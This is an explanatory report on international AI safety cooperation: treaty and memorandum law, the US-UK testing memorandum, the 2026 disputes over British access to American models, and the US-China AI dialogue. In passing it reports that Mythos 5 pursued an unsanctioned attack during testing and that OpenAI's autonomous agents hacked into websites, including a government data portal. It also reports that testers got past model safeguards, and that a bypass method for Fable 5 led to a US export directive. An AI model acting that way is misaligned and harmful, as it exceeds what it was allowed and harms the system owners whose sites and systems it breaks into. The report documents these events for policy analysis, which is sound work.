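# Bilateral agreements, summits and an international agency for AI safety: how they relate and which arrangements last

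## Kinds of agreement between governments, and what it means for one to last

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Governments have worked together on the problem since late 2023. Some have made bilateral agreements (between two governments), such as the memorandum that the United States and the United Kingdom signed in April 2024. Larger groups have endorsed declarations at summits, and more recently some governments have begun to set up international organisations. Few of these arrangements have legal force.

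### Treaties, memoranda and summit declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. The definition comes from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the British printing of a text that states negotiated in 1969 to codify the subject. The title of a document makes no difference, and the founding charter of an international organisation counts as a treaty like any other. (The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

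A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country without special authorization. Other officials generally need "full powers", a document from their government naming them as its representative. Signature alone sometimes binds a state, but the text often also requires ratification, a second act of consent that gives a parliament time to review the treaty. Until then, the signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith. A government cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so, under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969).

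A party can leave if the treaty has an exit clause or if all the other parties consent. Without either, a party can leave only if the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. The Convention also lets a state out when circumstances change fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state would struggle to use this argument to leave an AI treaty, since the negotiators would expect the technology to change.

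The legal consequences of breaking a treaty are fairly mild, and in practice the main penalty is that the other side stops complying too. If one side of a two-party treaty repudiates it or violates an essential provision, the other may end or suspend it. If the treaty has more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, though a state especially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any of the others may also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of them all, a rule that would suit arms control and perhaps AI. A state using these remedies must notify the other parties and normally wait three months for objections. If a dispute lasts another year, it can go to conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. The offender also owes reparation under general international law, but few courts can hear the claim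 unless both states have accepted their jurisdiction.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records what governments intend to do without creating legal obligations, and drafters signal this through their choice of words. A table in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, replaces "shall" with "will", "parties" with "participants", and "enter into force" with "come into effect". The British treaty lawyer Hill (2024) gives nearly the same list for the United Kingdom in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, however, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advises negotiators against "will", which for the United States can still express a binding promise, and suggests "should" or "intend to". The published summary of the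 US-UK memorandum, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), mostly uses "intend to".

An agreement's terminology does not always determine whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice treated a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty, and the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, is drafting conclusions on how to distinguish treaties from non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) describes the drafting committee's progress as of June. The deciding factor is the participants' common intention, which lawyers infer from all the elements together. Some members wanted a clause saying "this is not binding" to create a presumption that the agreement isn't binding; others objected that the rest of the text might contradict the clause, for instance by providing for dispute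 settlement. The committee settled on calling such a clause "normally sufficient".

Far more public bodies can sign a memorandum than a treaty. Fife mentions ministries, agencies and cities, some of which sign without authorisation from the central government. Legislatures also see less of these texts. The British government has no duty to notify Parliament of a non-binding instrument, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. In the United States, a 2022 amendment requires the State Department to report the more important ones to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that in every published case through July 2026, the department had relied solely on the president's constitutional authority. Those cases include the Islamabad memorandum that the United States signed with Iran in June 2026, so governments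 evidently use memorandums for serious matters too.

If a US president makes an agreement on his own authority, his successor can drop it the same way. That is a reason to expect memoranda to be fragile, but treaties differ less in this respect than the law suggests. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, on six months' notice. DFAT's model memorandum has the same notice period, sends disputes to consultation and rules out any tribunal. Because the memorandum is not binding, a government that stopped cooperating overnight would ordinarily break no law by skipping the six months. It would lose whatever the other side had been providing and some of its credibility with other possible partners.

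A summit declaration is looser still. Leaders or ministers endorse a political text at a meeting, often in general language and with no notice clause, because the text contains little to withdraw from. A government that loses interest can decline to endorse the next declaration or leave the subject out of it. In May 2026 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework for AI developers, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The framework remained, and no government had to withdraw from anything. Breaking a declaration has few consequences, partly because breaches of general promises are hard to see.

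### What an international agency can do

An international agency is a standing organisation with its own staff, set up by governments. Its possible functions differ mainly in how much a state must concede.

Building scientific consensus requires the least of governments. Experts read the published research and report what it supports and where it is uncertain, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. The United Nations now has a 40-member panel on AI, which presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

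An agency can also set standards, which are common technical rules on matters such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Governments then have to write these rules into their own law or practice. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. Governments have more reason to adopt a standard that comes with mutual recognition, because companies then avoid repeating the same test in every country.

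Auditing states means checking whether a government enforces the standards it has accepted. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air safety. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its inspectors and their records, and leave the country to supervise individual airlines. These audits are a form of verification, in which others check that a party does what it promised. However, they cover companies only indirectly.

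Site inspection goes further. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear facilities, measure the material there and compare it with what the state has declared. They need a right of entry, which a state normally grants through a binding agreement. The state must also accept that foreigners will see things it would prefer to keep private, which for AI could include companies' trade secrets and military work.

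The last function is to convene governments in an emergency. Most of the time this requires little more than keeping a list of contacts. Governments must decide beforehand which events they have to report, who may call a meeting, and how quickly. The head of the World Health Organization, for example, can summon an emergency committee when a disease threatens to spread across borders. An agency can convene governments without any power to inspect, but it will then depend on them to report their own accidents.

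### National AI institutes and their access to models

Much of the current cooperation takes place through national AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Both institutes do pre-deployment testing, which means checking models before release for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or weapons, and for ways around the safeguards. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*,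 published by the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Two governments can agree to test models together and still have none to test, because companies hold the models and give access voluntarily. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a framework, also voluntary, for up to 30 days of access before release. Most of the leading developers are American, so other governments depend on Washington as well as on the firms. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). In October Britain's AI minister said that his institute was testing the latest generation of models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to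 be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### Three senses of durability

People who call an agreement durable may mean that its text stays in force, that the activity under it continues, or that its parties keep to it even when doing so harms their interests. An agreement can be durable in one of these senses but not in another.

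Suppose two countries, Avaria and Boland, sign a memorandum under which their AI institutes intend to test new models together and warn each other of dangerous findings. It stays in effect until one side gives six months' notice. In the first year the institutes run two joint tests. Then Avaria's institute loses some staff and nobody proposes a third. Two years later Boland's testers discover that a model from a Boland company can help intruders break into power grids, and their ministry, worried about the company, tells Avaria nothing. Neither government has given notice, so anyone counting agreements in force would still include the memorandum.

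The text survived because it would continue unless someone deliberately ended it. DFAT's model memorandum likewise remains in effect until someone terminates it. A text's survival is therefore weak evidence by itself, especially when the text requires little.

Activity is better evidence of whether an agreement has lasted, but outsiders may not be able to see it. In June 2026 White House officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while it went on evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The British AI Security Institute's publications still include an assessment of one model, Kimi K3, made jointly with the centre. A lack of published joint work could therefore mean that cooperation has stopped or that it continues without being published.

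Compliance under strain is the hardest to establish, because it can be observed only when a party would have gained by breaking the agreement. Even an old agreement has not passed this test if no party ever stood to gain by breaking it. Observers may also credit an agreement for good behaviour that would have happened without it.

### Three meanings of "precedent"

Supporters of an early agreement often say that it sets a precedent, and the word covers three different claims.

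To a lawyer, "precedent" suggests a past decision or practice that carries weight in later cases. Precedent in this sense has a limited role in international law, where even court decisions do not bind later courts as they do in England or America. One of the International Law Commission's draft conclusions on court decisions (2025) is titled "Absence of legally binding precedent in international law". However, what states do after making a treaty can guide its interpretation, and Fife reports that members of the Commission's drafting committee stressed that an agreement need not be binding to count as such practice. A memorandum on AI could matter in this way only if there were a treaty for it to help interpret. There are few candidates so far, the clearest being the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI.

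A precedent can also be a template that others copy. In 2024 the American and British governments pledged to develop similar collaborations with other countries, and in May 2026 Britain signed a memorandum on AI testing with Australia (ADS Advance, *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026). Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, though. Foreign ministries keep model texts, so two memoranda may resemble each other because both drafters started from the same house style. Better evidence would be an unusual provision that reappears elsewhere, or a negotiator's statement of where a provision came from.

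The third meaning is that an agreement is a first step towards something larger, as when a bilateral memorandum grows into a treaty or an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* says that non-binding texts can serve as precursors that lay out the terms of a later agreement. But it also cites academic research showing that binding agreements have declined as non-binding instruments have become more common. That is only a correlation, but governments may be signing memoranda instead of treaties, rather than as a step towards them. Showing that an agreement was a first step requires some reason to think that, without it, the larger arrangement would have come later or not at all.

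### The main AI arrangements since November 2023

| Date | Arrangement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | Summit declaration |
| February 2024 | Partnership between the UK institute and France's Inria | Bilateral partnership |
| 1 April 2024 | US-UK memorandum on AI safety | Bilateral memorandum |
| 14 May 2024 | First official US-China talks on AI, Geneva | Bilateral dialogue |
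| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration at the AI Seoul Summit | Summit declaration |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | Treaty |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, United Nations | Political text |
| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting of the network of national AI institutes, San Francisco | Network of institutes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit declaration |
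| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposal for an agency |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 on an AI panel and dialogue | UN resolution |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains | Political declaration |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Summit declaration |
| May 2026 | Memorandum between the UK and Australian AI institutes | Bilateral memorandum |
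| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian, with AI executives present | Summit declarations |
| 25–26 June 2026 | US and 34 other countries sign a statement on AI opportunity, Washington | Joint statement |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | UN meeting |
| July 2026 | Network of national AI institutes meets in Seoul | Network of institutes |
| July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Founding agreement of an agency |

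## The US-UK memorandum and other agreements between allies

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes it covers. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), the record of Donelan's statement two weeks later, describes the memorandum as a way to follow through on commitments made at the Bletchley summit. It is the best documented of the agreements between allies, and a dispute in 2026 strained the cooperation around it.

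### What the two governments agreed

The UK government published a summary of the memorandum's key elements, so something missing from the summary may still be in the text.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, with common or at least compatible methods, software and procedures. The result of an AI test depends heavily on how the testers run it. A model that fails a hacking challenge on its first attempt may pass if it gets ten attempts or better tools. Two institutes that test the same model differently can therefore reach different conclusions, and then neither can safely rely on the other's results. Mutual recognition would require a shared method first, though neither government promised to accept the other's results.

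The most specific item on the list is a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Outsiders can check whether the test has happened, which they can't do for most of the other items. The plan is also undemanding, since testing a public model doesn't require early access from its developer.

The institutes also intend to collaborate on technical research and to "explore" staff exchanges. The wording on exchanges is weak enough that a government could satisfy it by holding a meeting. Exchanges may still matter more than the wording suggests, because much of the skill in testing models is hard to write down.

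The memorandum's provision on information sharing has the widest scope and the largest loophole. The institutes intend to share information across all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a developer gives one institute early access on confidential terms, that institute may be unable to tell its partner what it found. Either government can also narrow the cooperation a good deal by changing its laws. If the US put a model under export control, for example, American officials could stop discussing it with the British and still be acting within the memorandum.

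In the last item, the two countries pledge to seek similar arrangements with other governments and to work on international standards for testing. Donelan told Parliament that they would do this both bilaterally and in existing multilateral forums, including the Seoul summit the following month. She evidently saw no conflict between the two routes.

The summary includes no duration, exit procedure or budget, and it gives neither institute a right to test any particular model. The governments could hardly have promised that right, since the companies owned the models.

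### Joint tests since 2024

Access to models came through separate agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the American institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it examine major new models before and after release, and that it would work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

The institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and a second, of OpenAI's o1, that December. They had access to both models before release, so they went further than the plan to test one public model.

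The institutes tested each model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They asked it questions, gave it tasks that required software tools, and compared its scores with those of earlier models. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The institutes also tested the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American team got past them in most cases with methods that were already public. The institutes called the scores preliminary because they had little time for testing, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

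The two teams used partly different tests and reported their results separately, which falls some way short of the common method the memorandum describes. However, each institute could see the other's findings while the developer still had time to respond.

The public record since then is thinner. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described work with both institutes on weaknesses in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government and the British institute both tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. But a company can work with the two institutes separately. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is better evidence that the institutes still work together, and it didn't require an American developer's cooperation.

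### New names and the Technology Prosperity Deal

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would add a team on criminal misuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle insisted in the same document that the institute's work "won't change".

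The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June and has since changed its name again. The Commerce Department said the centre would, among other things, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That is an awkward task for a body that had agreed to develop international standards with a foreign partner.

Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British change as a retreat from safety to match American priorities, and says that both bodies now work only on security risks. The second claim goes too far, because in October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during testing, which is a safety question. Both bodies did narrow their focus, but because the two governments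 moved in the same direction, this probably harmed the partnership less than a split would have.

The two governments then signed a second, much broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives its full text, which covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum computing and several other fields. One item in a long list deals with the institutes, which are to advance their partnership by working on measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. Their shared mission is now "to promote secure AI innovation". The item does not mention joint tests. Other items concern exports of American and British AI and policies that favour its adoption.

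This memorandum does have an exit clause. Either government can give written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the memorandum ends after 180 days. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It leaves existing agreements between the two governments unaffected, so it did not replace the 2024 memorandum.

Under its most consequential provision, the memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider set of US-UK trade arrangements. In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the memorandum because it was unhappy with how the trade talks were going. A House of Commons committee concluded in July 2026 that those talks had failed to establish a new economic relationship or even certainty about trade, according to the BIST Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply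 chains after BIST reports*. That conclusion was about trade in general, but it suggests that the memorandum's condition has not been met. The memorandum is probably dormant, although its text survives.

This seems to have done little damage to the institutes' own work. British testers still received American models before release in the spring and summer of 2026, while the trade talks were going badly. Keeping the older memorandum separate may have helped, since it did not depend on tariffs.

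### The June 2026 directive

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model that April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings six days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a more limited group. Three days later, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity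 and accountability?*.

Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The directive was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government's reasons are less certain. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the method had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also attributed the order to a reported bypass.

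The House of Lords debated the matter on 16 June. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said that the British institute had tested both models before release and that the government was in touch with Washington, but she would not discuss American export-control decisions. One peer claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed only that the testing had taken place.

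Anthropic said the directive covered "any foreign national", which on its face included British government testers. The directive was not aimed at Britain, and American customers lost the models too, so it is little evidence of how Washington regarded its ally. It showed how quickly export law can override a cooperative arrangement, and members of Parliament drew that lesson. In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could be cut off from critical technology "at the whim of its partners".

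### The dispute over access in September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of organisations on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to give the model to the British institute for testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Liberal Democrat leader asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham answered in general terms about AI and national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

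The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, was more direct, telling a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter, which is the best official confirmation of any part of the dispute. Mint reports that de Zoete also said the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

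A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with Washington and the companies.

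The only sources for the White House's request are three unnamed people, including one official from each government. That is fairly good evidence for a news story, but it leaves the details unclear. Mint reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes the American official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with both governments testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, though the Americans may have started first. Nobody has said publicly when the White House made the request, so the refusal of Mythos 5.1 may have resulted from it or been Anthropic's own decision.

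The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position and American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither Donald Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He said the government had been working with Washington and the companies to "retain" access, without conceding that any had been lost. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan had told Parliament in January that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial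 Intelligence* (2026).

The only model Narayan named in his announcement was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request in September had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not prove that the disputed access had returned. He also did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The press nevertheless treated the matter as settled, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* said the White House had reversed a ban after lobbying by the minister.

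When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan, besides his warning about relying on "someone else's technology", said he was very confident that Britain could test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", according to NDTV Profit. He credited a gathering of ministers and AI executives that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. He did not present the testing as something Britain could claim under the 2024 memorandum.

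### Agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain was making agreements with other allies as its access to American models became less certain. It signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, it renewed a partnership with Canada that dated from May 2024. The table compares these agreements with the two US-UK memoranda, using what the governments have published.

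| | US-UK, April 2024 | US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | UK-Australia, May 2026 | UK-Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shared approach; at least one joint test | Best practices in measurement and standards | Joint research on how to test; shared best practice | Coordinated evaluations, to be explored |
| Information | All activities, subject to laws and contracts | Better understanding of advanced models | Emerging capabilities and risks | Regular exchanges; intelligence channels for sensitive reports |
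| Staff exchanges | To be explored | Included | Possible | To be explored |
| Wider cooperation | Similar agreements elsewhere; international standards | None in the item on the institutes | Support for the network of institutes | Common international security standards |

The Australian memorandum is the more modest of the two. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing expertise, conducting joint research and supporting the international network of institutes. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed, so most of the expertise will presumably come from the UK at first. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions possible staff exchanges and describes bilateral partnerships and the network as two ways the British institute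 shares its methods.

Canada's renewed partnership with Britain goes further. The two countries plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This gives them an established way to handle secrets, which a new agreement between testing institutes would otherwise have to create. They also plan compatible standards so that each can recognise sound security practices, a step towards mutual recognition that the 2024 memorandum lacks. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) refers to Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to a call for control of frontier AI that Canada's prime minister had signed at the United Nations, but it does not mention the network of institutes. This does not necessarily mean that either country has lost interest in the network.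 The omission may only reflect that the announcement came from the Cabinet Office at a time when leaders were making speeches about AI.

Shared provisions for exchanging staff and information don't prove that these agreements copied the American one, because such provisions are common in government memoranda. But the timing of the first Canadian partnership, announced the month after the US-UK memorandum, does fit the pledge to seek similar collaborations. By 2026, the institute's expertise may have attracted other countries more than the wording of an earlier text. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that April that the institute's evaluation of Mythos had made other countries keen to learn from it, according to Reuters.

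That expertise depends partly on American models. Neither Australia nor Canada has a developer that could replace OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so agreements with them cannot make up for lost access. Without new American models, a British institute would also have less to teach its partners. Burnham has since offered Britain's expertise to other countries more generally, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so another interruption would do Britain more harm.

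### Weak memorandum or strong relationship?

One reading of the events of 2026 is that memoranda between allies offer little protection. The US apparently withheld models from Britain, its closest partner in AI testing, and nothing in the published summary gave Britain grounds to object. Britain regained access after the minister lobbied for it, but he would not call that access permanent. A government planning its defences against AI-assisted hacking would want a firmer guarantee of access.

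The opposing view is that the relationship was strong enough to correct the problem quickly. Only 17 days separated Politico's report from the Telegraph's, although the restriction may have lasted longer. Washington also had practical reasons to restore access. The British institute has had about £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express. The figures cover different periods, but the gap is large enough that the United States probably gains a lot from British testing.

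The first reading seems right about the memorandum, with one qualification. The memorandum never promised access to models, which mattered most to Britain, so the White House did not break it. The September request strained the British institute's voluntary arrangements with American companies. The dispute therefore did not test whether Washington would keep a promise to London when it had strong reasons not to.

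The second reading needs more evidence than the speed of the reversal. Friendship and lobbying may explain the reversal, but other explanations would have produced much the same headlines in October. The White House had reportedly asked only for a delay until US agencies had tested the models, and those agencies may have finished. American policy was also shifting in general. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. And the companies had their own reasons to want the testing, since British researchers find flaws that the companies can then fix.

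A single case cannot separate these explanations, or show whether the memorandum itself made any difference. A better test would be how the United States treated an ally with a capable institute but no memorandum. If Japan, for example, had lost access in September and was still waiting in December, the British agreement would look more valuable, though Britain's intelligence ties could also explain the difference. The restriction was also a mild test because it lasted only a few weeks and ended before it had harmed either government much. After the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain waited twelve years for it to resume in full.

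## The US-China dialogue on AI

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have mostly discussed how to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, such as one of them mistaking the behaviour of an AI system for an attack. China has no prospect of getting American models to test, which is what Britain wanted, and neither government has offered to open its companies' work to the other.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the US government had sent them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

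An agreement for this purpose needs less trust than one between allies, because neither side hands over anything valuable in normal times. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says those talks rest on mutual interest and that the governments do not trust each other. Distrust becomes a problem when one side has to use the channel, since a government that had launched an attack would also want to call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came with something the other side could check, such as technical details that helped that side shut the agents out.

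### The talks of 2024

The first official talks on AI followed a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and gave accounts that had little in common. The US National Security Council said its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). In the Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass, another former US official, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different ideas of the agenda. The Biden administration did not hold a second round.

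Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said both leaders had affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the official Chinese summary included a similar statement. The commitment was narrow and probably required no change from either side, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch its missiles. The leaders made no follow-up arrangement, and Biden left office two months later. Still, both governments put much the same thing in writing, which they have not always done since.

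### The September 2026 agreement

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng settled on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, and suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

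Bessent and He, both economic officials, held the AI talks during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Being part of that mechanism gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior attention, but also exposes it to tariff disputes, much as the Technology Prosperity Deal exposed Britain to them. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two leaders extended it by only two months.

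After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments published separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both mention a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", a trivial difference. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement calls it AI throughout the passage. The name itself is unimportant, but if the governments differ on something this simple, they could easily differ on what counts as an emergency.

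Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing practices is much more limited than what the American and British institutes do, because each government can explain its methods without showing the other a model. But a detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge can itself reveal some of that knowledge, so the exchange may stay general.

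The nearest Chinese equivalent to Bessent's list is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account spoke to people involved in the negotiations. It proposed that the November round define "major risk" and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and the consequences of failing to report. It also proposed giving more countries a voice. These were a commentator's proposals rather than official positions, but on incident reporting they were more demanding than anything Bessent described.

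### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

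The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary contained similar language but no limits on military systems. The understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement issued after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

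The only evidence for a specifically military commitment is a description by one American official, Bessent, on television. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, and Beijing has not publicly contradicted him. The 2024 nuclear statement covered much less, but it is firmer because both governments wrote it down.

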